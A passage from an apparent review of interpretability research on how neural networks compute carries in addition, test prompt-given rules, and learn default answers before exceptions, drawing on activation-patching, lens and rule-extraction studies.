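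This method can handle one column that sums to 9, but not several in a row. The network could add 45 and 55, but it was unreliable on 445 + 555. The pseudocode that Quirke and Barez published gives 0005 for 457 + 548 instead of 1005. To find the thousands digit, it checks the hundreds, which sum to 9, and then the tens, which do not carry by themselves. It never checks the units, so it misses the carry that starts there.

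Even the recovered pseudocode may not describe exactly what the network does. A sequel, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), reports that the one-layer model answered 0901 to 555 + 446, whereas the pseudocode would give 0001. A simpler method would produce 0901 by adding each column and including only a carry that starts in the column immediately to its right. The pseudocode and the network thus seem to differ on the rare cases, where both are wrong.

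For the follow-up paper, the researchers trained 46 models, most with two or three layers, on addition, subtraction or both. They changed 60 per cent of the training questions to make difficult cases more common. The best 29 models made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions, and could solve sums such as 555555555 + 444444448, where the carry passes through a long row of 9s.

The researchers describe a method that would solve such sums from left to right. Each column gets one of three labels: 1 if it carries, 0 if it does not, and U, for uncertain, if it sums to 9. A function then combines the label X of one column with the label Y of the column to its right:

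TriAdd(X, Y) = Y if X is U, and X otherwise

For 457 + 548, the labels are U, U and 1. Combining the first two gives U, and combining that with the last gives 1, so the answer starts with a 1. The units column never gets a U, so the final result is always 0 or 1. Subtraction has the same structure. A column borrows if its upper digit is smaller than its lower digit and does not borrow if it is larger. If the digits are equal, the column borrows only if the column to its right does.

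The outputs of some attention heads did fall into three clusters, which matched the three labels. The heads' outputs therefore differ between the three cases, but the researchers had to intervene to find out whether the rest of the network uses the difference.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in one of its parts. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, a base and a donor, that differ in some chosen respect, then copies the activations of one part from the donor run into the base run and lets the rest of the network continue. If the answer changes towards the donor's, the copied activations carried information that affects the answer.

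Suppose the base is 457 + 542, the donor is 457 + 548, and we think a certain head's output indicates whether the units column carries. If we are right, copying that output into the base run should change the first digit of the answer from 9 to 1. If the network does not use the head for this, the first digit should stay 9.

A patch can also have a partial effect. A common measure uses the difference between the network's scores for two possible answers:

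R = (patched difference − base difference) / (donor difference − base difference)

R is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it moves the network all the way to the donor's result.

A patch can succeed without showing where a network stores a value. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a study of a small transformer that multiplies, points out that a patch after the last layer, at the position that produces the next digit, always transfers the donor's answer because no later layer can change it. Only patches in earlier layers, where later layers could still ignore or overwrite the new value, show where the network keeps the carry.

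A patch can also move something other than what the experimenter intended. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark paper, tried to swap the carry inside language models, and the carry seemed to appear in the middle layers at the last position. But in its examples the tens digit of the answer changed whenever the carry did, and the paper concluded that it had probably found the tens digit instead.

Quirke and colleagues applied patching to four of their accurate models. Swapping only the carry that decided a chain changed the affected answer digit, while control patches with the same kind of carry did not. This is good evidence that the networks resolve chains rather than just remember common sums.

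The patches did not fully support the three labels, however. The network computes each column's own carry early, as a yes-or-no value. It resolves chains of 9s later, around the point where an answer digit depends on the result, whereas in the published method every carry is settled by the time the network reaches the equals sign. A yes-or-no carry is enough if the network also has the last digit of the column's sum, because that digit is 9 only when the whole sum is 9. The networks postpone the decision, but they may not store "uncertain" as a separate value.

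One five-digit model contains something close to a default with an exception. At a late position, it recalculates a carry from nearby digits, although it computed the carry more accurately earlier. It uses the new result unless the two disagree, in which case it uses the earlier one. Its outputs are the same as if it always used the earlier result, so only an intervention could reveal the mechanism. The researchers suggest that the model learned the quick calculation first and the correction later.

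To check whether their map covered enough of the network, the researchers kept the parts on it and replaced all other activity with averages. In one model, 48 of 152 parts preserved 94 per cent of the original accuracy, while a random set of the same size preserved none. With a harsher replacement, the 48 parts preserved 62 per cent. The maps were worse for subtraction, because several heads delivered the same borrow and removing any one of them had little effect. Adding back the missing heads, about ten in a six-digit model, largely closed the gap in both models where the researchers tried it. They still do not know whether any single head identifies the column that decides a chain.

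### Carrying in language models

Networks trained only on arithmetic may not be a good guide to language models. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes adding digits and carrying the one as two separate tasks in small models, and tries to apply the findings to three fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language models. But Quirke and colleagues note that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining lookup tables with estimates of magnitude, which differs from how their models add.

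Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that some language models doing addition check only the next column to the right for a carry. They tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on five groups of 100 three-digit sums. The models did well when the middle column alone determined the carry into the hundreds. They had trouble when the middle digits summed to 9, whether or not the units produced a carry. In 147 + 255, for example, the first digit should be 4, but a model that ignores the units cannot tell whether it is 3 or 4. Simple classifiers identified the last digit less than 24 per cent of the time from the models' activations during the writing of the first digit. Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits at once, showed the same weakness with six-digit numbers.

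Baeumel and colleagues predict that a model that guesses at random whenever the next column sums to 9 will get 97.4 per cent of first digits right, but they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, the sum is 9 a tenth of the time, so the expected score is 95 per cent. The models scored between 94.6 and 98.0 per cent. Gemma scored 97.1 per cent without an example in the prompt and 98.0 with one, so it probably resolves some of the cases where the next column sums to 9. The difference between the five groups is better evidence for a short lookahead than the overall score.

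The carry can also come from a single weighted sum, with no postponement at all. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. The sum of the next column counts for a tenth, the one after that for a hundredth, and so on. For the thousands digit of 457 + 548, this gives

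9/10 + 9/100 + 15/1000 = 1.005

which rounds down to a carry of 1. For 457 + 542 it gives 0.999, which rounds down to 0. In this account, an error occurs when noise in the estimate pushes it across a whole number.

The model's off-by-one errors did peak when the carry potential was close to a whole number, and were rarest about halfway between two whole numbers. The best fit put the typical noise at about 0.05, at which a carry potential of 1.005 would round to the wrong carry almost half the time. The proposal has the same weakness as any rule that ranks its tests by weight size, because the weights of the columns furthest to the right are too small relative to the noise to affect the result reliably.

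Wen and colleagues also pushed the model's activations along a direction that should raise or lower the carry. Small pushes changed the answer when the model was near a threshold, and elsewhere it took larger ones. This fits their proposal, but they made the change in the final layer, where any large enough push towards another digit will change the answer, so the result is little evidence of how earlier layers compute the carry. The error pattern is not decisive either, since a model with a short lookahead would also fail on many sums near a threshold.

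Their evidence that the carry is the weak point is stronger. They trained classifiers to read the column sum and the carry from the model's activations, then used both readings to correct its answers, which brought the share of correct digits to 86.7 per cent. Using the true carry instead of the estimated one raised this to 96.0 per cent, while using the true column sum instead raised it only to 90.5 per cent.

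A model can avoid long chains by writing out its working from right to left, so that each carry appears in the text before the model computes the next column. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used written sums of this kind, in which the researchers could change the incoming carry without changing the rest of the arithmetic.

### Testing a condition and choosing a word

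Besides the rules that training builds into their weights, language models can follow a rule that first appears in the prompt. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. They asked whether one part of the model tests the condition and another chooses the word.

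Patching from an ordinary donor prompt cannot show whether a layer holds the condition's truth value or the answer. If the donor has a low number, its condition is false and its answer is "cat", so a successful patch could have moved either. Thavarasa and Sukumar therefore also used prompts that reverse the rule. The table shows their four prompts, with 7 and 3 as example numbers. The last two columns give the expected answer to the base prompt after a patch, depending on whether the patched layer holds the truth value or the answer.

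| Prompt | Rule for numbers above 5 | Number | Condition | Answer | If the layer holds the condition | If the layer holds the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | dog, otherwise cat | 7 | true | dog | no patch | no patch |
| Outcome donor | dog, otherwise cat | 3 | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Mapping donor | cat, otherwise dog | 7 | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Mapping null | cat, otherwise dog | 3 | false | dog | cat | dog |

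The patches from the mapping donor and the mapping null are the informative ones. Suppose the patch comes from the mapping null, whose original answer was "dog". If the layer holds only "the condition is false", the base prompt's rule turns "false" into "cat". If the layer already holds the word, the answer stays "dog".

The experiment tested three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, in six languages, English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala. All 18 combinations used the same 250 items. The researchers translated the rule and the labels around the examples, but left the numbers and answer words unchanged. They also repeated the experiment with "fox" and "owl". The models followed the rule at least 92.6 per cent of the time in every combination. The analysis used only items for which a model answered all four prompts correctly.

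For each combination, the researchers chose the layer where the outcome donor changed the answer most often. They had decided in advance to count a test as isolated if, at that layer, the mapping null changed the answer at least 60 per cent of the time and the mapping donor at most 20 per cent. Seventeen of the 18 combinations passed. Qwen3-8B in Tamil failed because the mapping null changed the answer only 57 per cent of the time, though it would have passed at a slightly earlier layer. The outcome donor changes the answer whether a layer holds the condition or the word, so it was a poor guide to the exact layer.

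The change from condition to word was sharpest in Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, numbered from 0. In English, the answer followed the condition when the patch was in layers 20 to 22, where the mapping donor never changed the answer and the mapping null changed it at least 97 per cent of the time. From layer 23 on, the answer followed the word. The mapping donor changed it 99 per cent of the time and the mapping null never did. In Qwen3-8B, the two stages were further apart and the change between them was gradual. The condition was clearest at layer 23, and the answer followed the word from layer 30. In Gemma-3-12B, the condition was clearest at layer 27 in every language, but the answer began to follow the word anywhere from layer 29 to layer 35.

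All these patches were at the last position in the prompt. Patching at the number's position had its strongest effect at layers 14 and 15 of Gemma-3-4B and no effect by layer 20. The model apparently tests the number where it appears, then moves the result to the end of the prompt, where a later layer uses it.

The middle layers might still hold the number rather than the result of the test. The four prompts cannot rule this out, since a copied 3 would also make the base prompt answer "cat". However, patching along a single learned "truth" direction recovered 67 per cent of the full effect, compared with 3 per cent for a random direction, which is evidence that the layers hold the result. Thavarasa and Sukumar say that patching between rules with different thresholds would show which one the layers hold. For example, a 6 passes the test "greater than 5" but fails "greater than 7". After a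 patch from the first rule to the second, the model should answer as if the test had succeeded if the patch carries "true", and as if it had failed if the patch carries the number 6.

The same stage appeared in Gemma-3-4B with other conditions, including whether a number is in the set {2, 3, 5, 7} and whether a letter is a vowel. It also appeared with three possible answers, with answers longer than one token, and with words such as "block" and "allow".

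The researchers had less success finding a part of the network that chooses the word. The attention heads that responded to reversing the rule were nearly the same as those that responded to changing the number, so no separate group of heads seemed to choose the word. The researchers then trained a small set of directions in the activations to switch the answer between "dog" and "cat". In all three models, these directions worked every time on new items with the same two words. If they represented something general, such as "choose the second option", they should also have switched "fox" and "owl", but they did so at most 1.3 per cent of the time.

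In Gemma-3-4B, the directions learned in English switched "dog" and "cat" in Tamil and Chinese prompts at least 97 per cent of the time, so they were tied to the words but not to the language of the rule. Training on "dog/cat" and "block/allow" together did not help with "fox/owl", though it had some effect on "flag/approve", which resembles one of the training pairs. The models follow the rule, so they must choose the word somehow, but these methods found no reusable part that does it. The search covered only linear directions in a limited set of layers, so it does not rule one out.

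The rule linking numbers above 5 to dogs comes from the prompt, not the weights, since the model follows both that rule and its reverse with the same weights. The weights contain a general ability to test a condition and look up the matching answer, and that ability is the most anyone could recover from the weights alone. For refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, training supplied both the default and its exception.

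### Early guesses and later revisions

A model whose later layers revise the work of earlier ones might start with a default answer and change it as it uses more information from the context. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) propose a similar idea, "guess-then-refine", in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. They studied GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B as the models continued Wikipedia passages cut off at random points.

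A middle layer does not produce a word, so the researchers had to decode its activations. The simplest method, LogitLens, applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. They mainly used TunedLens, which corrects the activations before applying that step. It replaces a layer's activations *h* with A·h + b, where the matrix A and the constants b are trained separately for each layer to make the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones.

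According to TunedLens, early layers favour very common tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75 per cent of the top guesses at the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. About 80 per cent of the first-layer guesses from this group differed from the final prediction, as did nearly all the guesses of rarer tokens. Llama3-8B showed a similar pattern. When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first became the top guess at around layer 5, whereas nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20.

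The common words could come from the decoding method. If a layer contained no information about the next word, TunedLens could do no better than ignore *h* and use its constants *b* to reproduce the average of the model's final predictions. Its top guess would then always be a common word, even though the model had made no guess.

LogitLens shows the opposite, with tokens outside the 1,000 most common dominating the early layers. Gupta and colleagues reasonably reply that LogitLens is known to decode early layers badly. They also found that TunedLens gives common tokens about the same average probability as the final layer does. But a lens that had learned only the average would do the same, so this doesn't rule out that the lens causes the bias toward common tokens. They also argue that a bias caused by the lens would appear at every layer. This doesn't follow, because a lens needs to fall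 back on common tokens only where the activations contain little other information.

In their strongest check, they retrained TunedLens with the influence of the word "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" remained the second most common top guess in the early layers. This makes it less likely that the lens guesses "the" just because the word was so common in its training data, though they tested only one word this way. About a fifth of the common guesses survived, which also suggests that the first layer contains some information. A lens that always guessed "the" would be right much less often, since the word makes up only 4 to 5 per cent of the text. Even the first layer probably contains information that "the" is likely after a word such as "of".

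Removing a default should change the network's answer in ordinary cases, so information about likely words does not count as a default on its own. Jumelet and colleagues came closer to showing such an effect when they separated an LSTM's biases from the rest of its computation. No one has run a comparable test on a transformer's early guesses.

Gupta and colleagues ran one patching experiment that does not depend on a lens. They copied activations from a model classifying a text as positive or negative into the same model as it answered a multiple-choice question. After a patch in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. After a patch in a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". This means the set of possible answers is settled partway through the network, and the final choice may come later. The model recovered from the early patches, which suggests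 that it does not depend much on any early guess at that position. The experiment recorded only the type of answer, so it could not show whether a patch changed the model's choice of letter.

The sentiment task produced a better candidate for a default. According to TunedLens, Pythia-6.9B on average ranked "positive" above "negative" until the last layer. Unlike "the", "positive" is a permitted answer, so the model could keep it when the text has no clear sentiment. Testing this would require removing the preference in the middle layers and checking whether the model still labels such texts positive.

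## Why training finds the default before the exceptions

Gradient descent usually learns a default early, because most of the training examples push the weights towards it. A single unit at the office door is enough to show this. Of 1,000 people, 950 are employees whom the door should admit and 50 are visitors whom it should turn away. The unit uses a sigmoid, written σ, to predict the probability that "allow" is correct:

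p = σ(b + w·visitor)

Let y be 1 when the right answer is "allow" and 0 when it is "deny". The usual loss for such a unit is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer, and the gradients are then

∂loss/∂b = average of (p − y)

∂loss/∂w = average of (p − y)·visitor

All 1,000 people contribute to the first average. Only the 50 visitors contribute to the second, because the term is zero for everyone else.

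If both b and w start at zero, the unit predicts 0.5 for everyone. The error p − y is −0.5 for each employee and +0.5 for each visitor, so the gradient on the bias is (−475 + 25)/1000 = −0.45 and the gradient on the visitor weight is 25/1000 = 0.025. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the bias rises 18 times faster than the visitor weight falls.

Now suppose the bias has risen until the unit predicts 0.95 for everyone. The errors are −0.05 for each employee and +0.95 for each visitor. These average to zero over everyone, so the gradient on the bias is zero. The gradient on the visitor weight is 50 × 0.95/1000 = 0.0475, nearly twice its initial value. The next training step therefore changes only the visitor weight, which encodes the exception.

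In a full run the two stages overlap, because both numbers change at every step. With a step size of 1, the predicted chance of entry develops like this:

| Step | Employee | Visitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 95 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The unit gives the right answer for employees after one step. Its prediction for visitors gets worse for about 16 steps, and the unit starts turning them away only after about 95. If training stopped at step 50, the unit would be right for 95 per cent of people but wrong for every visitor.

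The default's head start grows as exceptions become rarer. If the default covers a share q of the cases, the initial gradient on the bias is (2q − 1)/(1 − q) times as large as the gradient on the exception. This ratio is 18 when q is 95 per cent and 2 when q is 75 per cent.

### Average answers and simple rules

Larger networks also begin with a constant answer. The best constant answer is the best one a network can give without using its input, which for a squared-error loss is the average of the correct answers. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) proves that deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function, learn this answer first if they have biases and the data are suitably symmetrical. In such a network, each pattern that links inputs to answers grows along an S-shaped curve,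 and stronger patterns grow sooner. A bias works like an input that is on in every example, so it strengthens the pattern "give the average answer", even if the bias starts at zero.

A feature that most inputs share can have the same effect as a bias. Rubruck and colleagues trained image-recognition networks without biases on handwritten digits, and the networks still learned the average answer first. This early phase disappeared when the researchers moved each kind of digit to its own part of a larger picture, so that different kinds no longer overlapped. People learning over three days which plants went with which planets also chose the most widely applicable plants too often at first. That experiment could not show whether overlap between the pictures or something like a bias caused this.

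The average answer is the simplest default because it has no condition. Rules that use a single feature are the next simplest. Networks tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, which researchers call simplicity bias, so they may learn exceptions later even when the exceptions are not especially rare.

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, asked 207 people to sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in wings, antennae and body pattern. One feature gave the right answer for six bugs. The other two bugs were exceptions, marked by a combination of the remaining two features. Good and bad bugs were equally common, so always giving the same answer was no better than guessing. Each of the remaining two features was also equally common among good and bad bugs, so at zero weights a single unit like the one at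 the door would get no gradient from either. The exceptions need a hidden layer, as do the door's two exceptions for pairs of features.

When the bugs came in random order, people scored 44 per cent on the exceptions in the first block of 48 trials, which is worse than guessing. Small networks with 32 hidden units, given the same sequences, passed 60 per cent accuracy on the six regular bugs after a median of 48 trials and on the exceptions after a median of 144. In all 63 networks trained on a random order, accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance at some point in the first half of training. An untrained network would get about half of the exceptions right, so falling below chance is a sign that the network has learned the rule and applies it to the exceptions too.

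The hidden units showed the same pattern. After the first block, their activations for all eight bugs lay almost entirely along one line, from good to bad according to the rule, with the exceptions on the wrong side. Later, the activations also varied along a second direction, which separated the exceptions from the other bugs. Networks whose activations spread over more directions by the end of training did better on the exceptions, with a correlation of 0.70.

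The order of the examples affected what both people and networks learned. One order began with only regular bugs and gradually added exceptions, with the same total number of each as the other orders. At the final test, 65 per cent of people followed the rule with its exceptions, compared with 44 per cent after a random order and 19 per cent when the exceptions came mostly at the start. For networks, the figures were 51, 41 and 29 per cent. Part of the difference between networks came from their most recent training examples. After an extra block with the ordinary mix of bugs, starting with the exceptions no longer did any harm, but starting with the rule still raised accuracy on the exceptions by 4 percentage points. The researchers chose the networks' learning rate and noise to match the human results, which partly explains the close resemblance, but the benefit for exceptions appeared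 in 34 of the 35 settings they tried.

Simple features can also keep their priority after training ends. Du (2023), in *Neural Networks Are Implicit Decision Trees*, combined photographs with handwritten digits. In training, a 1 always came with a photo of a car or a cat, and a 2 with a dog or a truck. The photo alone determined the correct label, while the digit only narrowed it down to two. Du then tested the network on every combination of digit and photo. When the digit was a 1, the network answered "car" or "cat" 99.7 per cent of the time and labelled 99 per cent of dogs as cats.

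The network behaved like a decision tree that tests the digit first and uses the photo only to choose between the two remaining answers. Adding an even simpler feature, a white patch in one corner, put a third test above the other two. The simpler feature won even though it was less informative, whereas in a default hierarchy the more specific rule wins. When an input combines features in a new way, the network may therefore follow a default based on an easily recognised feature instead of an exception that depends on a harder one. Du inferred the tree from the network's answers alone, using data built to bring out this behaviour, so the result does not show that the network computes the tests in that order.

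### A default that covers few cases

In the door example, "allow" is both the default and the most common answer. The two can differ, as they did for verbs in the LSTM that Jumelet and colleagues studied, because a default is part of the procedure, however often that answer appears in the data. An experimenter can tell them apart by making the default answer rare in the data.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people are visitors and only 100 are employees, with the same rule as before. The initial gradient on the bias is now 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4, so the bias falls. At first the unit denies everyone, and an employee's predicted chance of entry drops to 0.28 before recovering. With a step size of 1, this probability takes more than 50 steps to pass 0.5. By then the visitor weight alone is enough to keep visitors out, and the bias can encode the default. A single unit can therefore learn a default that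 applies to a minority of cases, but it learns the exceptions first.

This question was central to a long dispute about language. Critics of neural networks argued that networks could imitate a default such as the English "-ed" only because most verbs take it. Arabic was a favourite counterexample, where only about 10 per cent of nouns take the regular "sound" plural, yet speakers use it for loan words and for new nouns that fit no other pattern. In *Learning the Arabic Plural*, Forrester and Plunkett (1994) represented nouns as points on a square, with two dense clusters of nearly 150 points each for irregular plurals and about 30 points scattered around them for the sound plural. They trained a network with 50 hidden units on these points, then tested it on a grid covering the whole square.

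They did this twice, with different positions for the scattered points. The first time, the sound plural stayed close to its own examples, and the irregular plurals spread into the empty areas. The second time, with the sound plurals placed more representatively, the network gave the sound plural almost everywhere outside the two clusters. The number of examples was nearly the same, so their positions caused the difference. Real Arabic is less tidy, because its sound plurals form many small groups of similar words.

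Prickett, Niu and Pertsova, in *Probing Neural Network Generalization using Default Patterns*, instead varied how often the default applied. In their invented language, a decision list sets the ending added to each noun. The ending is "wa" after a hissing sound such as *s* or *ch*, "ji" after any other voiceless consonant, such as *p* or *t*, and "lej" otherwise. The default "lej" applied to 90, 33 or 10 per cent of the training words. They trained a recurrent network, a small transformer and a logistic regression, which has one unit like the one at the door for each ending.

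In every version of the list, all three models reached perfect accuracy on new words of a familiar kind. The rarest ending always took longest to learn, even when that was the default. When all endings were equally frequent, the two neural networks still learned the default a little more slowly than the others, probably because the words that take it have less in common. Other researchers trained people and recurrent networks on a similar artificial system, with several irregular classes and a default, and found that both learned it in stages.

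In the models of Prickett and colleagues, the default results from competition between weights, much as it does in the door unit. The word-final sound *s* is voiceless, which favours "ji", but it also has features that favour "wa" more strongly. The default ending wins when the features favouring the other two endings do not add up to enough.

The models were also tested on words ending in *l*, which belongs to the default class but did not end any training word. Like *s*, it is made with the front of the tongue, and like the vowels, it is resonant. When the default was rare, the logistic regression had a weight of 1.8 from the tongue position to "wa" and only 1.4 from resonance to "lej", because the training data contained few resonant sounds. It got every word ending in *l* wrong, although it got them all right in the other two versions. The recurrent network and the transformer got 89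 and 84 per cent of them right, respectively.

The best evidence for a genuine default came from the transformer's mistakes. It had never seen two-sound words, and it often failed on those that began with a vowel and ended with a consonant. Between 80 and 86 per cent of these mistakes were the default ending, "lej", compared with at most 50 per cent if the model had picked a wrong ending at random. This held even when only 10 per cent of the training words took "lej", making it the least common ending, so a preference for the most common ending cannot explain the result. The transformer probably used the default because the inputs were aligned so that a two-sound word ended at a position it had not learned to use, which left it with little evidence for either exception.

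### Values that never appeared in training

A network does not always have a default answer for an unfamiliar input. In *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* (1994), Ling tested this with a single input that could be a, b, c or d, training on only a, b and c and then testing on d. In the first data set, the right answer was always the same as the input, and the most common example was a. In the second, the right answer for a was c, while b and c were still copied, so the most common answer was c. A sensible default for d could be either the most common answer or a copy of the input, d.

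The networks did neither consistently. Their answers changed with the random starting weights and with the way the letters were coded as numbers. The table lists the answers from 20 different starts, most frequent first.

| Coding of a, b, c and d | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | b, c | b |
| One input for each letter | b, c, a | c, b |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | c, d | d, c |

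The codes explain much of this. In the first code, d shares one digit with b and another with c, but none with a. In the last code, the closest value to d seen in training is c. When each letter has its own input, the input for d is zero in every training example. The gradient on a weight is an error multiplied by the weight's input, so the weights from d keep their random initial values.

Ling's larger experiment shows that a network can fail to extend a rule to new examples even when the rule covers every training example. The networks were trained only on regular verbs, whose past tense is formed by copying the stem and adding an ending. After training on 50 verbs, the standard network got 7 per cent of new verbs right, and after 1,000 it got 87 per cent. Ling's decision-tree program, which could fall back on copying an unseen sound, got 55 and 94 per cent. The networks' errors were mostly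 in the stem, where they changed or dropped sounds that had not occurred in training. These were small networks trained on few examples, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but a weight that never receives a gradient would stay at its starting value in any network trained this way.

There is also evidence that networks fall back on the average. Rubruck and colleagues (2024) cite work by Katie Kang and others, who found that networks tend to return to the constant answer when inputs differ from the training data. This finding fits inputs that activate few of the network's learned features, because the biases then have more influence on the result. It fits Ling's letters less well and does not fit the transformer that chose the rarest ending.

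The network's answer to a new case depends on which learned features the case activates. If the case shares features with an exception, the exception may spread to it, as "wa" did to words ending in *l*. If it lies among scattered examples of the default, or lacks the features of every exception, the default usually applies. If it depends on inputs that were always zero in training, the answer may just reflect the starting weights. The frequency of the default in the training data affects the answer in all these cases but does not fully determine it.

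### Early rules that survive

Training can also leave behind a simple rule that the finished network no longer seems to use. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Half the training strings were properly nested, such as "(())", and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could classify them all correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. To find out which rule each network followed, the researchers tested the networks on strings such as "))((", where the counts match but the nesting is wrong.

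On the unfamiliar strings, some networks followed neither rule and instead accepted exactly those that began with an opening bracket. This shortcut would be right about 75 per cent of the time on the training data, because it accepts every valid string and rejects about half of the invalid ones. These networks scored at least 99 per cent on strings of the familiar kind, so they must have been using something more accurate there.

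Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is a vestigial circuit, which the network learns early because it is simple and often right. On their account, other parts of the network later suppress it on the kinds of strings that occur in training. The loss does not require the network to remove the shortcut, so it can take over again when an unfamiliar string does not trigger the suppression. In this report's terms, the shortcut is an early default, and the corrections are exceptions learned from familiar data.

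Two findings support this account. First, the shortcut appeared in 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and in none of the 60 trained with it. Weight decay would be expected to gradually shrink a circuit that no longer reduces the loss. Second, many one-layer networks that ended up comparing the counts seemed to use the first bracket earlier in training. But the researchers could check individual answers at only five saved points in training, and they did not locate the circuit or the parts that suppress it, so the account remains a hypothesis.

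The same experiments show that disabling parts of a network can mislead researchers trying to recover its procedure. Li and colleagues made every attention head spread its attention evenly over the preceding text, which removes any pattern the heads had learned. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by an average of only 0.6 per cent, so a test on those strings alone would have made the heads seem almost irrelevant. On the unfamiliar strings, accuracy changed a great deal in many networks, sometimes for the better. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

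Some of the heads were nevertheless good predictors of the nesting rule. They distinguished the positions in a string where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, as a nesting check requires. Among networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a head that did this on familiar strings rejected most of the badly nested test strings. But evening out the attention made some of these networks reject more of those strings, so their heads had been interfering with the rule they predicted.

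## Reading rules from the activity of hidden units

One way to find out what a trained network has learned is to show it all its training examples again and record the activations of its hidden units. In 1995 Istvan Berkeley, Michael Dawson and three colleagues published such a method for small networks. They looked for groups of examples that produce nearly the same activation in a unit, worked out what the examples in each group have in common, and combined the groups into rules.

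### Activity bands

The method uses value units, which differ from ordinary units only in their activation function. A value unit adds up its weighted inputs as usual, then applies a bell-shaped curve to the sum, here called net:

a = exp(−π(net − μ)²)

The constant μ acts as the unit's bias and sets the centre of the curve. The activation is 1 when net equals μ, 0.46 when net is 0.5 away from μ, and 0.04 when it is 1 away. For example, with μ = 1 and two yes-or-no inputs that each have a weight of 1, the unit responds fully when exactly one input is on and hardly at all when both or neither are, which no single threshold unit can do.

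Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, describes the procedure in five steps:

1. Train a network of value units until it has learned the task.
2. Freeze the weights, present every training example again, and record each hidden unit's activation.
3. For each unit, plot the activations as dots along a horizontal scale, with a random vertical offset so that the dots do not cover one another.
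4. Look for activity bands, which are distinct clumps of dots.
5. For each band, find the "definite features" that its examples share.

A definite feature can be a single input that has the same value throughout the band, or a pair of inputs that are always equal or always opposite. The next step is to combine the bands across units. Each example falls into one band in every unit, so it gets a label such as [0-A, 1-C], which means band A of unit 0 and band C of unit 1. If every example with a certain label has the same answer, the label can serve as the condition of a rule.

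Berkeley and colleagues tried this on a network that had learned to identify the type of each of 576 short arguments and judge whether it was valid. The network had 14 inputs, ten hidden units and three outputs. Hidden unit 8 was easy to read. Its activations formed three bands of 192 arguments each, with averages of 0.03 for arguments containing "or", 0.11 for "if … then" and 0.82 for "not both … and". Most of the other units were harder to label because their bands had complicated lists of features that differed from one band to the next. In unit 3, 456 arguments fell into a band near zero that had no definite features. Berkeley and colleagues concluded that such bands hold whatever the other bands do not respond to.

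All valid modus ponens arguments ("if A then B; A; therefore B") fell into a single band in each of the ten units. The definite features of those bands almost matched the textbook rule. The one substantial difference was that they did not require B and the conclusion to be either both negated or both unnegated, because the restricted training set never made this necessary. A network that followed the recovered rule exactly would therefore also accept "if A then B; A; therefore not B". This is an inference from the bands, and Berkeley does not report testing it.

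Ordinary networks with sigmoid units did not typically show clear bands, probably because of the shape of the activation function. A value unit responds strongly only if its sum is close to μ, and few combinations of features produce almost exactly the same sum. A sigmoid unit responds strongly to any sum that is large enough, so examples with little in common can produce similar activations.

### The mushroom network

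Dawson and Medler (1996), in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, used activity bands to recover a default and its exceptions. Their data contained 8,124 descriptions of 23 kinds of mushroom, each with 21 features such as odour, gill size and habitat. Of these, 4,208 described edible mushrooms, and the other 3,916, labelled poisonous, described mushrooms that were poisonous or of unknown edibility. The network had four hidden value units, numbered 0 to 3, and one output value unit, trained to give 1 for edible and 0 for poisonous. After 108 passes through the data, the network classified every description correctly.

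All four hidden units had distinct bands. The edible mushrooms produced only four combinations, in which A is the band near zero:

| Unit 0 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Edible mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | 4,064 |
| C | A | H | A | 48 |
| D | A | J | A | 48 |
| D | A | K | A | 48 |

The first row is the default, which covers 4,064 mushrooms, or 96.58 per cent of the edible ones. Units 1, 2 and 3 mostly respond to signs of poison. Unit 1, for instance, responds to a foul odour. Dawson and Medler explain that the network classifies the mushrooms in this row as edible because it detects no signs of poison in them.

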